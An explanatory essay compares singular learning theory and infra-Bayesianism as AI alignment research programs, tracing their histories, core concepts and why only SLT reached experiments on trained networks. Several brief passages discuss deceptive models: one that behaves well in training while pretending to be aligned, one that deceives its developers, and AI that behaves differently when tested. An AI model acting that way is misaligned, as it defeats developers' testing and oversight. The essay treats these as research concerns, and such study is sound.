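# Singular learning theory and infra-Bayesianism: why one alignment program reached experiments on neural networks and the other did not

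## The two programs and what counts as empirical contact

Singular learning theory (SLT) and infra-Bayesianism (IB) are two mathematical theories of learning that researchers have applied to AI alignment, the problem of making advanced AI systems reliably do what people intend. SLT is Sumio Watanabe's theory of Bayesian statistics for models in which many parameter settings give the same predictions, including neural networks. IB, developed by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, is a theory of learning and decision-making for agents whose world is too complex for any of their hypotheses to describe exactly. Both require a lot of technical background, with SLT drawing on algebraic geometry and IB on convex analysis and reinforcement learning theory.

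Researchers have used SLT to measure properties of trained networks since 2023. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) lists applications to language models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and to a 9-billion-parameter reward model, a network that scores another model's answers. IB was first implemented in May 2026. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) tested a small simulated agent on slot-machine problems and a puzzle from decision theory. Nothing in the literature up to autumn 2026 appears to apply IB to a trained network.

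### How singular learning theory reached alignment

Watanabe set out singular learning theory (SLT) in his 2009 book, *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory*. Neural networks were one of his original motivations, though for years almost nobody outside a small group of his students and collaborators worked on the subject. Statisticians did adopt its widely applicable Bayesian information criterion for choosing between models, so SLT had practical uses unrelated to alignment.

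SLT reached alignment research through Daniel Murfet, an algebraic geometer at the University of Melbourne. In *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024), an interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, he says he was looking for a way to apply his kind of mathematics to deep learning when he first opened Watanabe's book. He decided that its thesis could not possibly be true and came back to it only later. Then Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who was interested in alignment, wrote to ask what SLT might contribute there. Murfet first answered that it would not be useful, but by the middle of 2023 he had changed his mind and had some preliminary ideas. SLT describes Bayesian learning as a passage through distinct phases, and he thought these phases might explain how structure forms inside a network during training, much as developmental biology explains how it forms in an embryo.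 Oldenziel, Jesse Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden and several of Murfet's students developed this into a research agenda called developmental interpretability.

Hoogland and van Wingerden became core members of Timaeus, a research organization that launched in late October 2023 to pursue the agenda. Timaeus lists four papers in its February 2024 progress report, *Timaeus's First Four Months*, and notes that the first two were mostly or entirely complete before the launch. One of those two, by Edmund Lau and colleagues, gave researchers a practical way to estimate SLT's central quantity on a network. This tool is therefore older than the organization, which matters for any explanation based on funding. According to a summary of 2024 on Murfet's author page at the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment research, the group had by then scaled its main techniques to models with billions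 of parameters.

### How infra-Bayesianism developed

Kosoy published her learning-theoretic agenda in 2018. It aims for a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents, and IB is one part of it. IB grew out of her scattered posts on what she then called incomplete models. Appel set out to condense them into one short article, found that the details did not work, and spent the next five months with Kosoy on a replacement, which appeared on 26 August 2020. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, by Kosoy and Appel (who posts as Diffractor), credits Kosoy with almost all of the ideas and theorems, and Appel with writing everything up and filling in the proofs. Its plans for later posts include bandit problems, game theory, an internal logic and applications to alignment research, but do not mention experiments.

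LessWrong, the forum where most of this work first appeared, lists the later dates on its *Infra-Bayesianism* index page. Kosoy published infra-Bayesian physicalism, an extension to agents that are part of the physical world they reason about, on 30 November 2021. A proposal to test its definition of an agent followed in August 2022. In April 2023, Kosoy restated the whole program in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, partly because readers kept mistaking IB for all of it. A paper on linear bandits came out in May 2024 and one on decision-estimation theory in April 2025, and during 2025 Brittany Gelb wrote a series of introductions for newcomers. All of this is mathematics or exposition. Aryal and colleagues, who had good reason to look for earlier implementations, describe the existing work as mostly theoretical.

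### The basic vocabulary

Both theories start from Bayesian learning, and a coin is enough to show its parts. Suppose that a learner wants to predict the tosses of a coin and describes the coin by one number *w*, the probability of heads. That number is the model's parameter. A neural network has millions or billions of parameters, namely its weights. The loss *L(w)* measures how badly the predictions under *w* fit the data: for each toss, take minus the logarithm of the probability that *w* gave to what happened, and average over the tosses. The prior is the weight that the learner gives to each *w* before seeing any data. The posterior is the weight after *n* tosses, and Bayes' rule makes it proportional to

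prior(*w*) × exp(−*n* · *L(w)*).

A parameter with a higher loss than its rivals therefore loses weight exponentially fast as data accumulate.

SLT studies how the posterior behaves when parameters are redundant. In the coin example, different values of *w* always give different predictions. Classical statistics assumes a condition of this kind, under which the posterior narrows into a bell curve around the best parameter. Neural networks violate this condition. Many consist of rectified linear units, which pass on positive inputs unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Doubling the weights that lead into such a unit and halving those that lead out of it leaves the network's output unchanged. Murfet considers these symmetries boring because every such network has them everywhere. More interesting redundancies vary across regions of parameter space. How much the posterior favors a region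 then depends on both its loss and how many nearby parameter settings do almost equally well. The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures this second factor around a trained model. A lower value means more such settings and a simpler solution.

IB needs a learning agent that both predicts and acts. An environment takes in the agent's actions and returns observations and a reward, a number the agent tries to make large over time. A policy is a rule that picks each action based on what has happened so far. Regret is the reward the agent loses compared with the best policy for the true environment. If a theorist can prove that total regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, the average regret per step goes to zero, and in that sense the agent learns.

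Most theorems of this type assume that the true environment is among the learner's hypotheses. When it is not, the situation is nonrealizable. In a 2021 interview with Filan, Kosoy argued that agents in the real world are normally in this situation. An agent has to compute with all of its hypotheses, so each must be simpler than the agent itself. A world that contains the agent, and perhaps others like it, therefore cannot be one of its hypotheses.

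Suppose the coin is fair, but the learner considers only two hypotheses, *w* = 0.3 and *w* = 0.9, with equal prior weight. After 100 tosses with 50 heads, the posterior odds in favor of 0.3 are about 2.5 billion billion to one, so the learner is almost certain of a false hypothesis. Now suppose someone offers it a bet on every toss that costs 60 cents and pays a dollar on tails. The learner accepts because it expects to gain 10 cents per toss, but it loses 10 cents per toss on average. The best policy is to decline, so the learner's regret after a thousand tosses is about 100 dollars, and more data will not correct its mistake.

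An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can instead be a set of probability distributions, such as "heads has some probability between 0.3 and 0.9", without assigning probabilities to the values in that range. The agent judges each action by its worst expected value over the set. (The full theory uses a more general object, the infradistribution.) For the bet, the worst case is 0.9, where the expected loss is 50 cents, so the agent declines and has no regret. If the probability of heads had really been 0.3, though, the agent would have passed up an expected gain of 10 cents a toss.

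### Four grades of empirical contact

A theory makes empirical contact when someone uses it so that the observed result could differ from what the theory led them to expect. The grades of contact include simulation, measurement, tested prediction and intervention.

Simulation means building the agent that a theory describes and running it in a toy environment. IB reached this grade in May 2026 with the experiment by Aryal and colleagues. Such an experiment can expose an error in the reasoning, or a calculation too slow to be practical. But because the researchers write both the agent and its world, it cannot show that any AI system built by other means behaves as the theory describes. SLT has no agent of its own to simulate. Its nearest equivalent is work on networks simple enough for exact analysis, such as deep linear networks, whose layers only multiply and add. Timaeus reported in February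 2024 that LLC estimates were accurate in deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters.

In a measurement, researchers take a trained network and compute a quantity that the theory defines. SLT reached this grade of empirical contact in 2023 with the method of Lau and colleagues. In early 2024, Hoogland and colleagues tracked the LLC of a 3-million-parameter language model through its training. Timaeus began unsure whether anyone could estimate the theory's central quantities at sufficient scale, and Ji and colleagues still question how well the standard method works on models with a billion parameters. IB has produced no measurements.

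A tested prediction exposes a theory to more risk, because the network's behavior may contradict it. In 2023 Zhongtian Chen and colleagues tested whether the LLC changes when a toy network moves from one arrangement of its features to another, and it did. The 3-million-parameter study then found stages in training that are hard to see in the loss curve. Murfet told Filan that a year earlier his group had been skeptical on this point, even for toy systems. However, SLT describes how a Bayesian posterior changes as data accumulate, whereas engineers train networks by repeated small corrections to the weights, and Murfet concedes that no rigorous argument yet connects the two processes. A failed prediction might therefore count against the assumed connection rather than against SLT itself.

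Ji and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, have since run a harder test on Pythia-1B, a language model whose developers released 154 snapshots of its training. They first used interventions to find the components that match brackets, then checked whether the geometry of the loss around each component changes when its causal role does. The two kinds of change were moderately correlated (a median partial rank correlation of 0.51), but largely because both followed a trend common to the whole model. The exercise counts as a test because it could produce a mixed result like this one. IB has had no comparable test on a trained network.

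Intervention is the most demanding grade. It requires using the theory to decide how to change a network, then checking whether the intended change occurs. SLT has had a candidate since January 2026, when *Patterning* appeared. *Patterning* treats the LLC as a target and links the training data to the network's structure through susceptibilities, which measure how much a property of a model shifts when the data distribution changes slightly. IB has no work close to this grade.

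The grades rank theories by how far they have been exposed to correction, not by their truth or importance. A theory that has only reached simulation may still be right about agents that nobody has built yet.

### Candidate explanations

Four explanations of the gap are plausible, and they do not exclude one another.

- Objects: the quantities of SLT are functions of a network's weights and loss, which anyone who has the model can compute, while those of IB belong to an agent with explicit sets of hypotheses about its environment, and nobody has shown where to find such sets in a trained network.
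- Estimators: since 2023 SLT has had a procedure that turns its central quantity into a number at tolerable cost, and IB has nothing similar for existing systems.
- Founders' priorities: Kosoy ranks the foundational part of her agenda first, whereas Timaeus promised in its first progress report to "maintain tight feedback loops between empirical and theoretical progress".
- People and money: within four months of its launch Timaeus had a team of six and a university group working beside it, while IB has depended on Kosoy, Appel and a small circle around them.

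Hardly anyone has compared the two programs in print. Murfet recalled that Kosoy's work was among the first alignment writing that made sense to him as a mathematician, but that it seemed "quite far from statistical learning theory", at least in the parts he understood. In half a sentence of her 2023 restatement, Kosoy calls SLT an interesting approach to the theory of deep learning. She does not prioritize that theory, because it already gets plenty of attention in academia and breakthroughs in it might speed up AI capabilities. Her *Learning-theoretic agenda reading list* includes Watanabe's book among the bonus materials. Neither Murfet nor Kosoy addresses why one program reached experiments on networks and the other did not, so any answer has to be inferred from the papers, progress reports and interviews that each side has produced.

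## Kosoy's case for building a theory of agents first

Kosoy thinks that alignment research needs a general mathematical theory of agents before anyone can have much confidence in a particular alignment method. By an agent she means a system that has goals, learns sophisticated models of the world and uses them to make long-term plans. This includes humans as well as machines. She makes the case mainly in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, her 2023 overview, and in *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy on the Value of Theoretical Research for AI*, a conversation with Will Petillo. The interview probably took place between November 2023 and May 2024, based on which work she describes as published and which as forthcoming.

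Kosoy concentrates on agents because she thinks both the danger from AI and the protection against it involve them. An AI that models the world well and plans toward the wrong goals could cause a catastrophe. She doubts that a harmless but weak AI would help much, since someone else could still build a dangerous one. Protection would have to come from AI that models and plans just as well but has the right goals.

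### Proof, extrapolation and vocabulary

Her first argument compares alignment with cryptography. Cryptographers prove that breaking a cipher would require solving some other problem, which they have good reason to think is intractable. They rarely prove outright that nobody can break it. Kosoy wants models in which researchers can prove that an AI design is aligned, or at least state a well-supported conjecture that it is. Any remaining doubt would then concern the assumptions of the model. She prefers this to a series of plausible steps, each of which might be wrong or rest on an unstated assumption. Even with a proof, someone would have to check that the model's assumptions hold in the real system, just as a secure protocol does not protect a user whose password is their birthday. She expects this check to take knowledge from fields such as physics and cognitive science.

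Kosoy's second argument is that without a theory, it is hard to know whether experimental results from current systems carry over to larger systems, other architectures or new kinds of task. She told Petillo that researchers might measure a steady trend and miss a phase transition just beyond their data, or that developers might switch to algorithms that behave quite differently. Engineers usually respond to such surprises by fixing what went wrong, but after a global catastrophe nobody would be left to do so. She compared the situation with climate science, where physics explains why carbon dioxide warms the planet. AI researchers, she said, are like someone who knows that carbon dioxide and temperature are correlated but has no physics to explain why.

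Kosoy also questions what the experiments would measure. A company might count an AI as aligned if it follows its designers' intentions closely enough to be a profitable product. She argues that alignment in this sense could change abruptly even if capabilities improve smoothly, so a long record of good behavior would not establish that more capable systems will also behave well.

Her third argument is more modest. She expects a theory of agents to help people reason better about agents even when they calculate nothing, just as knowing what heat, work and entropy are helps them reason better about engines.

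Kosoy's program lacked experiments because she put theory first, and she did not defend the lack as a principle. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes theory and experiment together as potentially "extremely powerful" for extrapolation, even if the theory cannot make numerical predictions on its own. In the interview, Kosoy said that theorists should tell experimenters which questions are interesting, and experimenters should give theorists new phenomena to explain. She thought that theory was lagging behind and that additional researchers should work on it. She described SLT researchers as much more connected to experimental work, "which is good". She planned to start an experimental group that would work closely with her, but had not yet done so.

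The extrapolation argument supports theory in general more than a theory of agents. SLT is a theory of how learning passes through phases, so someone worried about an unseen phase transition in a neural network could reasonably start with SLT, and Kosoy needs further reasons for starting with agents.

### Results that need no data

One of those reasons is that theorists can make progress on agents without waiting for experiments. Algorithms are mathematical objects, so researchers can study them in a way physicists cannot study an unobserved particle. Kosoy told Petillo that people may already know enough physics and other science to answer all the questions with mathematics, although she would still use empirical data to speed up the work.

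Kosoy starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of a perfect agent. AIXI treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about its environment and gives shorter programs more weight. It updates these weights as observations come in and always takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run it, because some of the programs never halt and there is no general way to tell which. Kosoy organizes the foundational part of her agenda around this and other defects of AIXI. Another defect is that AIXI's goals can only concern its own observations, whereas a person may care how many people have malaria without ever meeting them.

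Two of the problems in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* show how this kind of work proceeds. Learning theorists usually look for a bound on an agent's regret. Suppose an agent must choose between two doors, and the one it takes locks behind it. In one possible environment, the left door leads to a permanent reward and the right door to nothing, and in another the doors are swapped. An agent that does not know which environment it is in cannot keep its regret low in both. Kosoy calls such irreversible situations traps. Most known guarantees assume there are no traps, although the real world is full of them.

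Her second example shows that excluding traps is not enough. An agent sits at a terminal and receives a reward only after entering the right password. A wrong attempt just sends it back to the beginning. A password of 20 binary digits contains 20 bits of information but has 1,048,576 possible values, so trying them one by one takes about 524,000 attempts on average. Each extra digit adds one bit and doubles the search. No regret bound can therefore grow only in modest proportion to the length of the environment's description. Theorists have to weaken the guarantee or assume more about the environment, and they can learn this without running any experiments.

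Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, calls Kosoy's approach "desiderata-first" in *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*. Kosoy starts with precise criteria that would make an algorithm safe, then looks for algorithms that provably meet them. The more popular approach starts with an algorithm that might lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, and looks for a way to make it safe. Kosoy's approach leaves little to test early on, because the program consists of definitions and theorems until someone finds a suitable algorithm. A researcher who starts with an existing network can take measurements immediately.

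### Why deep learning is not her focus

Kosoy told Petillo that she leaves deep learning aside because nobody has a good mathematical theory of why it works. Theorists can largely explain why some older methods work, such as support vector machines, but their results on neural networks cover very simple cases, such as networks with two or three layers. Engineers worked out most of the important details of neural networks by trial and error.

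Kosoy would want a more general theory even if someone explained deep learning, because today's algorithms may not be the ones that lead to AGI. She also thinks "aligned" should be defined for agents of any kind, not just for one family of algorithms. The theory has to cover humans too, because she wants to use it to describe how an AI could learn what a person values. Her preferred alignment proposal, Physicalist Superimitation, depends on this, and its description does not refer to the weights of a language model. The AI would work out which computations the universe is running, identify the agents among them, use causal relationships to find its user, and infer the user's values from their thoughts and behavior. It would model the user as an imperfect learner who does not always act in their own interest.

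Kosoy sees three ways in which her theory of agents could eventually affect real systems. Someone might develop a theory of deep learning that fits together with hers, so that researchers could prove things about agents built from neural networks. Her theory might instead lead to new algorithms that replace deep learning. Finally, engineers might reason by analogy from the theory, as they did when they modeled deep Q-learning, a method for training game-playing networks, on a simpler algorithm that theorists understood. The first route would need SLT or a rival theory of deep learning to succeed, and Kosoy has hoped that other people would supply one.

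### What the agenda is working on

Kosoy now leads a small group called the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL). Kosoy's proposal to hire another researcher, *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, lists three main areas of work.

Compositional learning theory is the closest of them to deep learning. Theorists have proved that a network cannot always learn from data in a reasonable time, even when some setting of its weights would describe the data perfectly. In practice networks learn from text, sound and images, so these data presumably share some property that makes learning possible. Kosoy suspects that the property is compositionality, meaning that the world consists of parts that a learner can model more or less separately. This can exponentially reduce how much a learner has to learn. If an outcome depends in an arbitrary way on 20 yes-or-no features, the learner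 has to fill in a table with 1,048,576 entries. If the outcome breaks down into ten known parts that depend on two features each, ten tables with four entries each are enough. According to the proposal, the theory may explain why deep learning generalizes, or may lead to competing algorithms with strong guarantees.

Work on metacognitive agents, which reason about their own reasoning, extends reinforcement learning theory to agents that are uncertain about the results of calculations they have not yet done. For example, someone may know how to compute the millionth digit of pi without knowing what it is. Kosoy hopes this extension will show how an agent can avoid traps and give a formal account of AI systems that improve themselves.

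The third area concerns several agents that learn about one another. If Alice predicts Bob by simulating him, and Bob does the same with Alice, neither simulation finishes. Theorists call this form of nonrealizability the grain of truth problem. Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein proposed a solution in which the agents consult an idealized device called a reflective oracle. There are many such oracles, and *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* objects that the solution works only if every agent uses the same one, as though a single designer had coordinated them. The group is trying IB instead, because IB hypotheses can describe another agent incompletely.

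Training for new researchers has followed the same priorities. Kosoy (2025), in *[Closed] Gauging Interest for a Learning-Theoretic Agenda Mentorship Programme*, asked applicants for experience in proving original theorems. A typical project was to explain an existing idea more rigorously and perhaps prove some basic results about it. None of the sample topics was an experiment. A reader of the post asked her how she rated SLT, whether it was connected to her agenda, and whether there were dangerous topics to avoid. Eight months later, the question still had no reply. The programme did not go ahead that year, for lack of funding.

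### Language-model agents and the risk of publishing

Kosoy was more explicit about current AI systems in an online discussion of a proposal by Abram Demski, another theorist of agency, to develop safer AI technology that companies might choose to adopt. One participant argued that any version of IB able to compete with language models would amount to a change in how developers train those models to act as agents, or in the software around them, so that they generalize more cautiously. Few of IB's theorems would still apply, the participant argued, leaving mostly a general pessimism under uncertainty.

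She answered that she does not usually regard a safer language-model agent as a viable route to aligned AI. Her best guess remained Physicalist Superimitation, and she thought researchers needed to complete the theory of agents before they could be confident about any approach. When the participant doubted that anyone could complete such a theory, she explained that she meant complete in the sense that information theory is, since it exists and engineers can use it to build communication systems. Complexity theory would also qualify, although its most famous conjectures remain unproven. She added that "create" would have been a better word than "complete".

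She declined to discuss rough practical versions of IB because doing so in public seemed "exfohazardous", forum jargon for information that could do harm if it spread beyond the people who already have it. The worry here is that a practical recipe might make AI systems more capable before anyone knows how to align them. She had also broken off a remark to Petillo about what current systems lacked because it was "not good information to have out there".

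If Kosoy is right about the risk, she would not want anybody to publish some of the most informative tests of IB, which could help explain why it has so few experiments. The argument is consistent with her reluctance to work on the theory of deep learning, which she also feared might speed up AI capabilities. But it is hard for outsiders to assess, because they cannot tell whether someone is withholding a promising implementation or none exists. The other participant replied that the conversation could not get any further on those terms.

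Her caution is also hard to reconcile with the work on compositional learning theory. That work could help people build stronger systems, either by explaining why deep learning generalizes or by producing the competing algorithms that Kosoy mentions as another possible result. She may think that rigorous theory is worth the risk and rough implementations are not, since the theory would also help with alignment. That position would be coherent, but other researchers could weigh the risks and benefits differently. It also gives no reason to avoid harmless tests, such as a small simulation like the one by Aryal and colleagues, which is far from being a competitive AI system.

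### Whether there is enough time

Kosoy's order of work makes sense only if dangerous AI is far enough away. She told Petillo that she expected "multiple decades" to pass before AI posed an existential risk, and that predictions of AGI within ten years seemed a little extreme. In the discussion of Demski's proposal, she gave better than even odds of having more than 15 years. The background to that discussion was the AI 2027 forecast, with its deadline of roughly two years. She does not appear to have published a newer estimate.

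Other researchers expect much less time. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the chance that AI will fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2028 at a bit below 30 percent, up from about 15 percent. It also predicts that by the end of 2026 AI systems will manage half of the reasonably difficult software tasks that would take people years or even decades, if the results are easy and cheap to check. The post describes its probabilities as unstable, and they do not directly contradict Kosoy's estimate, because automated AI research is not itself a catastrophe and 30 percent is less than half. Still, a chance of that size is a serious problem for Kosoy's program, since she said in 2023 that most of the work lay ahead and that she could not say whether the solution would arrive in time.

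The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has funded Kosoy, spent most of its history on mathematical foundations but then turned to public outreach and policy, because its leaders believed that too little time remained for the theory. Kosoy replies that policy can only gain time, and that people will need something to do with it. She also said in the discussion of Demski's proposal that no method was likely to reduce the danger much within two years. If she is right, a timeline that short does not favor experiments over theory. Her argument is weaker if five or eight years remain, because experimental work on existing networks might produce partial safeguards in that time, whereas a half-finished theory of agents might be of little practical use.

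In an older post in *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform*, Kosoy suggested that systems trained to imitate people might approach human-level intelligence and then stall. With enough computing power, a learning algorithm may be able to model a human mind but not the world as a whole. It could then imitate human reasoning without having a general ability of its own. Automation would advance rapidly, but it could still take a long time to find the missing ingredients. She offered this as a possibility, not a forecast. It is also less reassuring now that companies train language models by reinforcement learning as well as imitation, since a system that learns from its own successes could learn to do better than the human examples.

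AI might speed up the theory too. Computers can easily check a formal proof, so proving theorems resembles the software tasks in Redwood Research's forecast. Choosing the right definitions is harder to automate, because no program can check whether a definition of an agent captures what matters about agents.

### Whether an untested theory could answer the wrong question

That difficulty would remain even with unlimited time. Kosoy begins with plausible assumptions, builds a theory and sees what comes of it. According to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, there is evidence for a theory if the theory is rich, connects with other bodies of knowledge, explains things or proves useful in practice. A theory could be rich and connect with other knowledge but still describe agents that nobody will ever build. Its theorems would all be correct, so proving more of them would not reveal the mistake.

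She also argues that every fundamental question about agency matters for alignment. If people do not understand some aspect of agency, she reasons, an AI that lacks it is probably too weak to protect humanity, and an AI that has it is probably misaligned, because human values are a small target that designers are likely to miss when they cannot explain part of how the AI works. This is a good reason to want a full theory eventually, but it does not help anyone choose between questions, and it could justify almost any amount of preliminary work. It also assumes that designers must understand an ability before they can align an AI that has it, which evidence about trained systems might support or undermine.

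At least one of Kosoy's own research areas needs facts from outside mathematics. A neural network that learns to recognize handwritten digits can also memorize the same images with random labels, which leave it no pattern to generalize. No theory can therefore explain the network's success from the network alone. The theory must also assume something about the data, and researchers could use existing networks and datasets to check whether real data are compositional in the required sense.

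Kosoy accepts that such checks are necessary at some point. When a reader asked what evidence she would want before trusting a powerful AI to act on a world scale, she described a detailed mathematical theory with assumptions validated by computational experiments and other sciences. She disagrees with more experimental researchers mostly about when to begin testing. Waiting avoids spending effort on tests of a theory that may still change, but researchers could spend years proving theorems from a wrong assumption before anyone notices.

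## The Timaeus case for testing theory on networks as it develops

The founders of Timaeus began testing early because they did not know whether SLT would be useful for real neural networks. Timaeus listed its main uncertainties in its first progress report. Researchers might be unable to estimate SLT's central quantities at sufficient scale, or its predictions might fail for realistic models, especially language models. Phase transitions might be rare in neural networks, or impossible to detect. More theorems would not have settled these questions, so the group made measurement its first task.

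Murfet explained to Filan that SLT describes the Bayesian posterior with a formula that becomes accurate as the number of data points grows. The formula omits smaller terms that nobody knows in full, and with finite data those terms could hide the transitions the theory leads people to expect. The formula could therefore be correct and still be a poor guide to a toy network, let alone a language model. Murfet thought that in mid-2023 people could reasonably suspect SLT of being a "nerd-snipe", a problem that absorbs clever people without being useful.

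Early results also changed the group's ideas. Timaeus had set out to look for phase transitions, a term that suggests sudden change. The transitions it found were consistent with SLT's definition but were not always fast in training steps, so the researchers started calling them developmental stages. A theorist without data would have had little reason to make that correction.

Timaeus treated measurement as a means to alignment. It wrote that people should judge its basic science by what it contributed to alignment, and that it was "impatient" to connect the two. It also planned more theory, because its work on structural generalization, which asks how a model's internal structure affects its predictions when the inputs change, needed new mathematics.

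### Why experiments need a theory

In an online discussion of SLT in 2024, a mathematician working with Timaeus argued that the many alignment researchers who experiment on networks without a theory like SLT can conclude less from their results. An isolated experiment supports a claim about one network and perhaps an explanation of similar ones. An experiment that confirms a fundamental theory also supports the theory's other consequences, including those for networks nobody has examined. The mathematician thought that machine learning had produced many one-off experiments whose explanations led to no further progress. On this view, critics should judge the early Timaeus papers as tests of SLT's basic claims, and not only by how useful each finding is.

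In an example the mathematician gave, simple manipulations of SLT's main formula suggested in mid-2023 that a network would sometimes become simpler while its loss barely changed. The researchers later found such stages in small transformers, the type of network that language models use.

Kosoy takes a similar view of combining theory with experiment. But a successful prediction strongly supports a theory only if the result would have been surprising without the theory. It also supports only the parts of the theory used to make the prediction. Finding stages in a small transformer does not show that SLT can predict how a large one will behave on unfamiliar inputs.

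### The comparison with steam engines

Hoogland made a historical case for theory in a 2025 talk, *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*. In the early 1800s, engineers improved steam engines by trial and error, using higher pressures and temperatures to make them more efficient. In 1817 a steamboat's boiler exploded at Norwich and killed ten people. Parliament set up a committee, which recommended wrought iron instead of cast iron, safety valves and pressure tests. According to Hoogland, it also called for research into how pressure, temperature and efficiency are related. Over the following decades, physicists developed thermodynamics, a microscopic explanation of heat, and theories of when materials suddenly fail.

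Hoogland thinks AI is at the stage of the committee, with guardrails as its safety valves and tests for dangerous capabilities as its pressure tests. Developers also have scaling laws, which describe how performance improves with more data, computing power and parameters, but these do not reliably predict when a particular ability will appear. He hopes SLT can help explain such regularities, just as thermodynamics explained the behavior of gases.

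The comparison supports Timaeus's order of work, since people studied working engines before they had a good theory of heat. Kosoy's worry about catastrophe also applies. Parliament could investigate the Norwich explosion because almost everyone survived it. Hoogland shares this concern and wants to understand the worst failures before they happen.

The history also gives skeptics some support. The committee could recommend better iron and safety valves without thermodynamics, so practical measures may do a lot of good before a theory exists. It is unclear how much such measures would help with AI, because an AI system, unlike a boiler, may behave differently when it is being tested.

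### From training data to behavior

Timaeus's case for applying theory to alignment starts with training data. Hoogland points out that developers use much the same techniques to make models capable and to make them well behaved, and mostly change the data. Training a model to predict internet text gives it general abilities, while training it to predict examples of helpful answers is called safety fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning improves reasoning when applied to mathematics problems with checkable answers, and is a standard alignment method when applied to human preferences. Hoogland also notes that one architecture gives very different models when trained on different data, while different architectures often learn similar internal representations from the same data.

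Timaeus set out the full route in its report on 2024, under the name "S4 correspondence", after the four kinds of structure it links:

- The training data and the architecture determine the loss landscape, meaning how the loss varies across all possible settings of the weights.
- The landscape and the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights, determine the course of learning.
- Learning selects the algorithms inside the finished model.
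- Those algorithms determine how the model behaves on new inputs.

Measuring the middle links might reveal a problem that testing misses. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues argue in *You Are What You Eat* (2025) that two networks can perform equally well on their training data but compute their answers differently, and so generalize differently. For example, if two networks learn addition from examples with sums below 100, one might memorize a table while the other learns to carry digits. Both would score perfectly on these examples, but only the second could add 70 and 80. The alignment version of this problem is a model that behaves well in training because it is pretending to be aligned. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues conclude that standard tests cannot give enough assurance about widely deployed, generally intelligent systems.

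Murfet described a related danger to Filan, building on an argument by the alignment researcher Nate Soares. Some patterns in data explain far more than others. Arithmetic, for example, applies to many situations. If networks learn such patterns more deeply, abilities like reasoning and planning may survive a large change in circumstances, while the behavior that developers added with a relatively small amount of alignment data may not. Murfet wants tools that show which structures in a model are deep and which are fragile. He called this a motivating story without much support yet, and said it was hard to tell exactly how it would help with alignment.

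Susceptibilities are a step toward such tools. Suppose developers shift a small fraction *h* of a model's training data from encyclopedia articles to computer code, and φ(*h*) is the expected value of some property of the model afterwards, such as how easily users can talk it out of its safety rules. For small *h*,

φ(*h*) ≈ φ(0) + *h* · χ,

where χ is the susceptibility. If χ is 3 and *h* is 0.01, the property rises by about 0.03. The approximation says little about large changes, such as the move from training to deployment, which are the ones Murfet worries about. Hoogland suggests adding higher-order terms and hopes that researchers will not need many of them.

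The longer-term aim is patterning, which works backwards from a desired structure to the data that would produce it. Hoogland compares it to materials science, where researchers can sometimes start with the properties they want and find a recipe for them. Patterning is harder than prediction because several datasets may lead to the same structure, and there may be no practical way to produce some desirable structures. The whole approach also depends on an unproven link between Bayesian learning and ordinary training. Hoogland's group tries to make up for the missing proof by checking the theory's predictions on real networks.

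The UK's AI Security Institute has adopted similar aims for part of its alignment research. The goal of its *Learning Theory* agenda is to find what influences the learning process and turn those influences into "levers of control".

### Whether better understanding helps

In the 2024 discussion, a skeptical participant replied that the mathematician's case amounted to saying it is generally good to understand more about how training works. The skeptic thought this reasonable but weaker than the case for projects with a more direct route to safety. In the skeptic's view, the experiments showed that SLT could make some correct and non-trivial predictions, but not that it was useful. The skeptic added that almost any test for a large internal change would have found the stages in the small transformers. The mathematician answered that some of the later stages did not show up clearly in the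 loss, and that nobody would have known in advance which of thousands of other measurements to watch.

The mathematician and the skeptic agreed that much of their disagreement came from different expectations about fundamental science, and they came close to agreeing on a test. The mathematician asked whether it would matter if SLT made verified, non-trivial predictions about the effects of safety fine-tuning. Interesting predictions, or a notable improvement in predicting how models behave, would shift the skeptic's view considerably, the skeptic said. The mathematician conceded that there was no such proof yet.

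The skeptic also objected that researchers testing methods on today's networks have no example of the most worrying kind of model, one that deliberately deceives its developers. A method that works on the internals of an honest network might fail on a deceptive one. The skeptic allowed that a sufficiently robust scientific result might carry over, and Timaeus hopes to find such results. Even so, Timaeus, like Kosoy, must rely on extrapolation for the most important application.

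In its report on 2024, Timaeus accepted part of the criticism. It considered SLT a scientifically sound account of deep learning, but wrote that this did not yet establish whether the understanding SLT offers would make a difference to safety.

### Whether SLT could speed up AI capabilities

Filan asked Murfet whether SLT carries the risk that Kosoy sees in any theory of deep learning. Murfet said he had discussed the question at length with colleagues and remained very uncertain. He said theory is hard to judge in advance because one breakthrough can suddenly explain a great many things. He warned that his answer might look foolish within six months.

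Murfet's answer depends on whether dangerous capabilities require a deeper understanding of learning. If AI progress is going to stall without that understanding, SLT might supply it and lead to better architectures, which Murfet considers the main way SLT could do harm. If developers can reach dangerous capabilities without it, SLT makes little difference to when they get there, and its possible benefit to alignment matters more. He leaned toward the second possibility because progress in capabilities so far "requires essentially no theory", but said he would reconsider if capabilities reached a plateau that theory could break. Alignment might be a different kind of problem that does need theory, in which case the success of trial and error in deep learning is not a good reason to expect it to work for alignment.

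This is a reasonable argument for working on SLT in general, but less reassuring about patterning. As Hoogland says, alignment techniques are also capability techniques. A method for choosing data to give a model better values could presumably give it better planning skills too, and companies could use it whether or not progress had stalled. Murfet said his group favored work that seemed to help alignment more than capabilities, but admitted he had no systematic way to weigh the two.

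### Plans for 2025 and 2026

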